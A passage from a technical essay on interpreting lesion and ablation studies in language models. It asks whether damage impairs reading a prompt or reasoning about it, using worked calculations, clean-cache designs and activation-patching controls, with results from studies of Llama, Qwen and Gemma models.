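Nanda describes how a model reading "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" retrieves facts about Jordan at the token "Jordan", before it reaches the words that show which fact is needed. "Basketball" and "Chicago" both become available there, and a later position selects the one that fits. An ablation at every position could remove "basketball" from the token "Jordan" and leave the name intact. The model could then identify who the sentence is about but not which sport he plays, even if the ablation did no damage where the model produces the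 answer.

There is good evidence that later positions read J-space content stored in the prompt. *Verbalizable Representations* added the direction for "lightning" at the user's tokens and told the model that a thought might have been implanted, and the model usually reported lightning. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best relay J-space content between positions cut such reports from 54% to 9% of trials. Disabling random heads from the same layers did not reduce them. The ablation may therefore have removed inferences from the context, intermediate steps from the answer positions, or both.

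A better check would ask for something the passage implies but does not state. Another appendix experiment used sentences of this kind, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model could still name the implied country with the J-lens direction for "France" removed from the earlier workspace layers. So it can make at least some simple inferences without the matching direction in those layers, although removing one direction is a much smaller lesion than removing ten.

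Survival is also weak evidence because the ablation may be incomplete. Nanda points out that the J-lens only approximates the directions the model uses, so removing the lens's directions leaves part of each concept behind. *Looped Transformers* tested models that run the same layers several times. One of them rebuilt a single deleted direction in its next pass but could not rebuild the wider J-space content.

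### How much of the loss failed reading can explain

When the reading check and the reasoning question both suffer, the next step is to estimate how much of the second loss follows from the first. In an invented experiment, a full lesion lowers the reading check from 95% to 60% and reasoning from 80% to 48%. Assume that the model can solve a problem only if it passes the check on that problem. The intact model then solves $80/95 = 84.2\%$ of the problems that it has read. If the lesion had harmed only reading, the model would solve the same share of the problems it can still read:

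$$0.60 \times \frac{0.80}{0.95} = 50.5\%$$

Failed reading would therefore account for $80 - 50.5 = 29.5$ of the 32 points lost. The other 2.5 points are the difference between 50.5% and the actual score of 48%. As with the four conditions, the split depends slightly on the order of the calculation. If we instead use the lesioned model's success rate on problems it has read, $48/60 = 80\%$, failed reading accounts for 28 points and the other 4 remain.

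The estimate depends on several assumptions.

- The model never solves a problem that it failed to read, whether by guessing or by a shortcut.
- The check covers all the reading that the reasoning question needs, and the model fails it only when reading has failed.
- The problems that become unreadable are, on average, as easy to reason about as those that remain readable.

Correcting for guessing is simple. If both questions have four options, chance alone gives a score of 25%. The reading score falls from 70 points above chance to 35, so half of that margin remains. If the reasoning score's 55-point margin also halves, the predicted score is 52.5%. Failed reading then explains 27.5 points of the drop in reasoning, instead of the 29.5 calculated without the correction.

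The third assumption is more troublesome, because the lesion determines which problems remain in the sample. Suppose the lesioned model can still read 60 of 100 problems, and these are the short, simple ones. The intact model might have solved 54 of those and 26 of the 35 that became unreadable, for a total of 80. Losing the 35 then explains 26 points of the drop. On the 60 readable problems, accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, which leaves 6 points unexplained, more than twice as many as before. From the totals alone, failed reading could explain anywhere from 20 to 35 points. Experimenters should therefore compare the intact and lesioned models on the same surviving problems.

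Scoring only the problems on which the lesioned model passes the comprehension check can still make it look better at reasoning than it would be if it had read every problem correctly. A lesion does more damage on some problems than on others, and the model is more likely to pass the check where the damage is smaller. Its reasoning probably suffered less on those problems too.

A clean cache avoids this selection because it restores the encoding of every problem, rather than keeping only the problems whose encoding survived. It also tests the estimate. If failed encoding causes the failed checks, the answer-only lesion should leave reading at 95% and reasoning at $0.95 \times 0.80 = 76\%$, while the context-only lesion should leave reasoning at about 50.5%. If the answer-only lesion instead lowers reasoning to 60%, either it damages answering more than the calculation implied, or the clean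 cache and the damaged answer positions do not work well together.

Running the check in all four conditions helps decide between these possibilities. Accuracy on the check might have fallen to 60% because the lesion caused damage at the answer positions, where the model retrieves the fact and puts it into words. If the model fails the check with a clean cache, it encoded the passage correctly and the lesion impaired its ability to use it.

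### Single and double dissociation

The J-space results are what neurologists call single dissociations, in which a lesion impairs one task and spares another. The usual objection is that the impaired task may simply need more of some general resource. A double dissociation adds a second lesion with the opposite effect, so that lesion A impairs task X more than lesion B does, and lesion B impairs task Y more than lesion A does.

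A single general resource cannot produce that pattern if having less of it never improves either task. If A impairs X more than B does, A must leave less of the resource than B does. A should then impair Y at least as much as B does, but in that pattern B impairs Y more.

The appendix experiment with implied countries seems to show a double dissociation. The model had two tasks: to name the country a sentence implied, and to name a country the sentence was *not* describing. On the 63 items that *Verbalizable Representations* used, the intact model gave the implied country a probability of at least 85% in the first task and at most 15% in the second. Removing the direction for "France" between 38% and 54% of the way through the network left performance on the first task almost unchanged, but made the model about five times as likely to answer "France" in the second task when it should have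 avoided it. Removing the direction between 75% and 92% of the way through impaired performance on the first task and improved it on the second.

But one tendency, the readiness to say "France", could produce both results. A high readiness helps naming but hurts avoidance, so the argument about a general resource does not apply. The late ablation clearly reduces this readiness in both tasks. If the early ablation increases it in both, the rise would barely show in naming, where the probability was already near its ceiling. The paper's own explanation is that the early representation helps the model suppress the word, and removing another concept from the same category had a smaller effect. Log-odds from the naming task would help decide between the two explanations, because they can still rise when the probability is near its ceiling.

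A lesion can spare reading and impair reasoning, but the reverse should be impossible on the same passage, since a model that has not read a problem cannot reason about it. To test whether reasoning is intact when reading fails, the experimenter has to present the problem in a way that doesn't depend on reading. In a 2026 study, people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, solved logic puzzles that were presented without verbal instructions. If the instructions had been in words, a failure to understand them could easily have been mistaken for a failure of logic.

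A clean cache serves the same purpose for a transformer, because it lets the damaged answer positions use the intact model's encoding of the problem. A double dissociation between encoding and answering would therefore require two lesions, one that lowers accuracy when applied to the context but not when applied to the answer positions, and one that does the opposite.

The checks can also be modeled on tests for aphasia. Clinicians test naming, repetition, comprehension and spontaneous speech separately because a patient can lose one and keep much of the others. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* applies a similar battery to damaged models. This battery is better suited than the J-space battery to showing which part of language has failed, because it tests repeating a sentence separately from understanding it. It is less suited to explaining a loss of reasoning, unless the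 experimenter adds reasoning questions about the same sentences.

A patient who can hardly speak may still understand, so clinicians often accept a nod or a pointing finger as an answer. Similarly, the Gemma model in *Artificial Aphasias* wrote almost nothing after losing key weights, so it would fail any check that requires a sentence. Comparing the log-probabilities it assigns to two fixed answers, such as 48 and 36, tests whether it has kept the fact without requiring it to write anything.

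## When the reasoning is done while reading

Splitting a lesion by position separates reading from reasoning only if the model does all its reasoning at the answer positions, but it can also reason while reading. In the eggs problem, the model has both numbers by the full stop after "It sells 30", so it could subtract there and store 18 in the cache before it reaches the question.

Suppose the model subtracts 30 from 48 while reading the context, and a lesion disables the component that subtracts. The answer-only lesion does no harm, because the answer position only has to copy the 18 from the clean cache. The context-only lesion prevents the model from storing the 18, so accuracy may collapse, even though the cache still holds 48 and 30 and the model would pass a comprehension check on either number. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that the component is used for reading rather than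 arithmetic.

How much this objection matters depends on how often models reason at context positions, and that seems to vary with the task.

### Sums that wait for the last token

The best evidence for late reasoning comes from *All for One*. In its main task, Llama-3-8B had to answer sums of three numbers, such as 42 + 20 − 15, in a single token without written steps. The experiment stripped down the model's 32 layers, numbered from 0, in three stages.

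1. In layers 0 to 14, no position can use the particular numbers at other positions. The paper's same-token averaging, called context-aware mean ablation, ensures this: $\tilde{x}_t = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P(x \mid x_t)}\big[m(x', t, 15)\big]$, where $m(x', t, 15)$ is the vector at position $t$ after the first 15 layers.
2. In layers 15 and 16, the last token can attend to every position. The others can attend only to themselves and to the marker that opens the text. The paper calls this attention-based peeking, and it works by setting all other attention scores to minus infinity.
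3. From layer 17 up, the last token can also attend only to itself and the opening marker.

Under these restrictions, no information about the first number reaches the position of the second, so no context position can hold a partial sum. The table shows how often the stripped-down model was right on the prompts that the full model had solved.

| Prompt | Full model's accuracy | Share of correct answers kept |
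|---|---|---|
| A + B + C = | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C = | 93.2% | 94.4% |
| A − B − C = | 74.8% | 99.5% |
| A − B + C = | 29.6% | 31.2% |
| A × B = | 93.7% | 71.0% |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% | 100% |
| Word problem, addition | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| Python program, addition | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The poor result for A − B + C may be because the full model already performed poorly on that task. Llama-3.1-8B solved 97.7% of the same problems when intact, and still solved 96.7% of those after the lesion.

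The transfer to the last token takes only two layers, 15 and 16, and both are necessary. Extending the first stage by one layer made accuracy collapse. In the otherwise intact model, stopping the last token from reading the other positions in layer 15 alone caused a large drop on every task. The stripped-down model still solved 95.5% of the A + B + C sums with 59 of the 64 attention heads in these two layers removed. Two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B, needed seven or eight layers for the transfer and kept only 44% to 79% of their correct answers on sums of two numbers.

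These results show that Llama *can* add without partial sums at context positions, though the full model might still store them redundantly. But the large drop from blocking one layer of attention at the last token suggests that the answer still depends on a late transfer from the context positions, whatever they hold by then.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz seem to have found the opposite, because noise at earlier tokens ruined the model's answers to short sums unless it was added in about the top 10% of the layers. However, both the models and the lesions differ. A last token that attends to noisy positions may pick up the noise, whereas attention-based peeking stops it from attending to those positions. The numbers could have reached the last token by the middle of the network in both cases, and the noise could have disrupted the computation after that.

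The failure on word problems is more troubling for lesion studies, because most of them use word problems. It occurred even with prompts as simple as "John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have". *All for One* suggests that the model needs further components to understand the language in such prompts. The model may need the earlier layers to read the prompt by attaching each number to its owner, or it may start adding before the last token. The experiment doesn't show which of these happens, so finding that a model does arithmetic late on bare sums is not good evidence that it does so on GSM8K.

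### Two-hop questions

The results differ for questions about stored facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, called the bridge entity, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. For *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such queries and removed those that a model could answer without the song or without the word "performer". They then used Patchscopes, which copies a vector into another prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents.

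On queries that LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the vector at "Imagine" produced the bridge entity in 46% of cases, first at layer 8.9 on average. The vector at "is" produced the final answer in 74% of cases, first at layer 13.5 on average. If the boundary is the last prompt token, the song's position falls within the context, so a clean cache would already contain the result of the first step and an answer-only lesion would test only the second step.

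Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from "is" to "Imagine" in windows of seven layers and checked whether the answer changed. Using this test and two decoding methods, they found important information passing between the two positions in 78% to 97% of the correctly answered queries, depending on the model. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a query counted if just one of the three methods gave a positive result, and the block also stops the name of the song from getting through.

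In their other intervention, back-patching, they took a vector from a later layer and fed it into an earlier layer at the same position, which gave the model extra layers to work with. In LLaMA 3 8B, back-patching at the song's position corrected 39% of the queries that the model had failed despite knowing both facts, and back-patching at the last token corrected 47%. Biran and colleagues conclude that the model often resolves the first step too late to finish the second. But they counted a query as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has several hundred pairs, so some of the successes may be luck.

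*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that later steps use what a context position has worked out. It studied a model that runs the same layers repeatedly, on chains of ten facts. At the position $p$ of the last entity the model had resolved so far, the experiment replaced only the part of the vector that identifies the entity:

$$h_p' = h_p + P_{\text{entity}}\big(h_p^{\text{donor}} - h_p\big)$$

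Here $P_{\text{entity}}$ keeps only the directions that distinguish entities. A donor with a different entity redirected the next few steps of the chain, while a donor that had reached the *same* entity by another route left the answer unchanged in more than 99.5% of cases. So the model was using the identity of the intermediate entity, not some other trace of the donor prompt.

The order of first step, then second step, does not hold for longer questions. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with two to four steps. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable in Llama 3 8B.

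| Steps in the question | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

In the four-step questions, the answer was readable before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model recalls likely answers at the last token, directly from the wording of the question. They tested this by replacing single vectors with ones from a run in which noise had corrupted the subject. In GPT-J, an older and weaker model, early layers at the last tokens mattered more than the subject, while in Llama 3 8B the subject mattered much more. The stronger model thus seems to depend more on computation at the context position. The model may also have guessed some answers, because the selection required it to know every single fact but, as described, did not remove questions it could answer with part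 of the wording missing.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts looked for reasoning that builds up step by step through the layers. To find the last layer at which the model still uses a token, they replaced that token's vector at one layer with an uninformative average. In a sum, Llama 3.1 8B used every number until about the middle of the network. It did not need the later numbers in later layers, as it would have if it had added them one after another. The result for a two-hop question was less clear.

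They also skipped a layer at all positions up to a randomly chosen point in the answer and measured the effect only after that point. With $e_l$ for the size of the effect of skipping layer $l$, they calculated a depth score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The score rises if later positions depend more on deep layers at earlier ones. It did not rise with the number of steps in a question or the difficulty of a mathematics problem, although each level had only 20 examples. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) confirmed the limited use of depth in Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. Earlier positions therefore seem to supply their information by the middle of the network, however long the chain of steps. That would allow a model to finish one step while reading, as in the *Imagine* queries, but not to work through a long chain with each step in a deeper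 layer than the last.

Sums and facts may differ because computing a partial sum requires the model to bring two numbers to one position first. The link from "Imagine" to Lennon is already in the model's weights, so the model can look it up at the song's own position. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found the same early resolution when the relation comes after the entity. The bridge entity was strongly present at the first relation's token by layer 5, and the second step followed in the upper layers.

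### Does the model prepare for later tokens?

At each context position, the model predicts the next token. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two ways the model could also produce results there that are useful at later positions. In pre-caching, the model computes something useful only at later positions. With breadcrumbs, the results that help predict the next token also happen to help later.

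To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, in which an error at one position cannot change what the model learns to compute at earlier positions. Such a model has no incentive to prepare. In an artificial task, the target at position $n$ was

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

where $z_n$ is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It pays to compute $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ and store it, although it never helps at that position. With $p = 0.3$, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03, close to the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero. Even with $p = 0.01$, when about 90% of the stored values are never needed, the ordinary model learned to store them and reached 0.096, compared with 1.10.

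Natural text gave a much smaller difference. A small GPT-2 had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training and 5.33 when it could not use earlier positions. Training earlier positions to prepare for later ones therefore accounts for only about 6% of what the model gained from its context. The gap grew with model size up to 2.8 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards, and the training texts were only 64 tokens long.

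A small gap does little to solve the problem for lesion studies, because breadcrumbs cause it too. Text that says a shop had 48 eggs and sold 30 may well continue "so it has 18 left". A model could compute 18 at the full stop just to predict that continuation, and the answer position could then read the result without the model having planned for it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found a simple case of looking ahead in Qwen3 models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right next word is "an", because "accountant" follows. Features that represent "accountant" were already active at "is", and switching them off made the model less likely to write "an". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently. Since "is" is the last prompt token, this preparation counts as computing the answer rather than reading the context,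 but it shows that at a single position, a model can work out more than the next word.

In other experiments, the model does part of the reasoning while reading the prompt. Ok and Lee's models did better when the passage came before the question and options than when it came last. Ok and Lee took the option tokens' vectors from the passage-first prompts and pasted them into the passage-last prompts, which raised average accuracy from 54.5% to 60.5%. Those vectors contained the result of comparing each option with the passage. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy slightly more, to 62.8%, because the model could then make the comparison at the repeated tokens.

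Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used prompts such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is". They ran the model on a version with one fact flipped and replaced the vector at one position with the vector from the correct run. In the middle layers, this had the most effect at the last token of the expression, which comes before "C is". That token's vector may have held the truth value of C, or only the facts needed to work it out.

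Models seem to do less of the reasoning while reading when a passage describes a series of changes. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama-13B descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove and move objects, ending in "Box 1 contains the". They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a vector. At the last token, the probes identified whether an object was in the box in question almost 90% of the time, where chance is about 50%. They located objects among all the boxes less than 30% of the time, where chance is about 12%. Probes also failed to find the updated contents in the model's vectors for the sentences that described the changes. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant objects only after the query specifies a box. A linear probe can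 miss information stored in a more complicated form, so this is good evidence against the model keeping a simple running list of what each box contains, but not against all inference during reading.

### When no single position holds the result

A search for stored reasoning can fail because it looks at one position at a time. *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, presented at ICLR 2026, studied how a model works out a task from a few worked examples. At single positions in Llama-3.2-3B, probes identified the task with 100% accuracy. But replacing the vector at one position with one from a different task never made the model switch tasks, in any of its 28 layers. Replacing the vectors at the output tokens of all the examples together made the model switch in up to 96% of 50 trials, with the best result at layer 8.

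Damage gave a matching result. Disrupting any one example position had no effect, but disrupting the query position changed the outcome in 53% to 100% of trials. The examples hold the identity of the task in several copies or parts, so a researcher who damaged one position at a time would have wrongly concluded that only the query matters.

### Changing the question on a fixed cache

The simplest precaution is to put the question after the passage, so that it can't affect how the model reads the passage. In the *Imagine* query, the words "spouse" and "performer" come before the song title, so the model can use them to select what to look up when it reaches the title.

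Some questions are easy to predict from the passage, though. A story about a shop that sells eggs is likely to be followed by a question about how many are left. To test whether the model worked out the answer while reading, the experimenter can keep one clean cache of the passage and ask different questions from copies of it, all under the same answer-only lesion. Two such questions are how many eggs are left (18) and what the two numbers in the passage add up to (78). If the lesioned model still gets the first right but fails the second, it may have stored the 18 while reading.

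Another possibility is that the lesion spared subtraction and damaged addition. A second set of passages, in which the shop *buys* 30 eggs, separates these explanations because the natural question there is about the sum instead of the difference. If the lesion spares the natural question in both sets, anticipation is the better explanation. If it spares subtraction in both, the lesion damages addition more.

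If the boundary comes before the question, the lesioned model also has to read the question, so the experimenter should check that the model still understands both questions.

### Holding back a premise

The experimenter can also withhold a premise the model needs until after the boundary. A cache that contains only "A shop has 48 eggs" can't contain the 18. But the damaged positions then have to read the missing premise as well as reason from it, so the comparison needs three kinds of prompt.

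| Prompt | Before the boundary | After the boundary | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early premise | A shop has 48 eggs. It sells 30. | The shop is in Leeds. How many are left? | 18 |
| Late premise | A shop has 48 eggs. The shop is in Leeds. | It sells 30. How many are left? | 18 |
| Reading check | A shop has 48 eggs. The shop is in Leeds. | It sells 30. How many did it sell? | 30 |

The sentence about Leeds keeps the number of damaged positions roughly equal. Suppose the answer-only lesion lowers accuracy from 90% to 85% with the early premise and from 90% to 40% with the late one, while the reading check hardly changes. Most likely, the model normally subtracts while reading, and the lesion impairs subtraction. If accuracy falls to 40% in both versions, the model was probably leaving the subtraction until later even without the lesion.

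The closest published example is the second prompt order that Chen and colleagues tested, which puts the logical expression before the facts, so the expression's tokens can't contain its truth value. With this order, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 74.2% in Qwen3-8B but rose slightly, from 65.1% to 66.7%, in Mistral-7B, on a task where guessing scores about 50%. Premise order can affect accuracy even in the intact model, so each order needs its own intact baseline.

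### Finding a stored result and testing whether the model uses it

Neither design shows where the 18 is. To find out, the experimenter has to look for it at context positions and then change it. Looking is not enough, because a probe can read information at a position where the model doesn't use it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) showed this with rhyming couplets. If the first line ends in "fright", for example, the model has to end the second with a rhyme such as "night". In the largest Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models tested, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break after the first line. Ma and Rui then replaced the vector at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. Almost none did in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models got the rhyme from the last word of the first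 line instead.

For the eggs problem, a useful donor is the same passage with 59 eggs and 35 sold. The experimenter copies the vector from the full stop after "35" in the donor to the full stop after "30" in the original passage, then asks the model how many eggs are left. Each possibility predicts a different answer.

| What the model takes from the copied vector | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
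| The number sold | 48 − 35 = 13 |
| The opening stock | 59 − 30 = 29 |
| The difference, or both numbers | 24 |

An answer of 24 is still ambiguous, but asking for the sum instead can resolve the ambiguity. The model should answer 94 if the copied vector supplies both numbers, and should still answer 78 if it supplies only their difference.

The controls resemble those for any spliced state. A donor with the same difference but other numbers, such as 58 and 40, should leave the answer at 18 if the model reads a stored difference. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) adds two more controls in a task with chains of invented facts. One copies the same activity into a random position, and the other uses a donor entity that appears nowhere in the current prompt. Every altered chain in that study also leads to an answer in the prompt, so a successful change produces a specific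 new answer instead of an error.

If copying one vector does nothing, the experimenter should copy several together, such as those at "30", the full stop and the question's tokens, before concluding that the model stored no result. If the vector at the full stop does hold the result of the subtraction, moving the boundary to just before the full stop puts the subtraction on the answer side, where an answer-only lesion can affect it.
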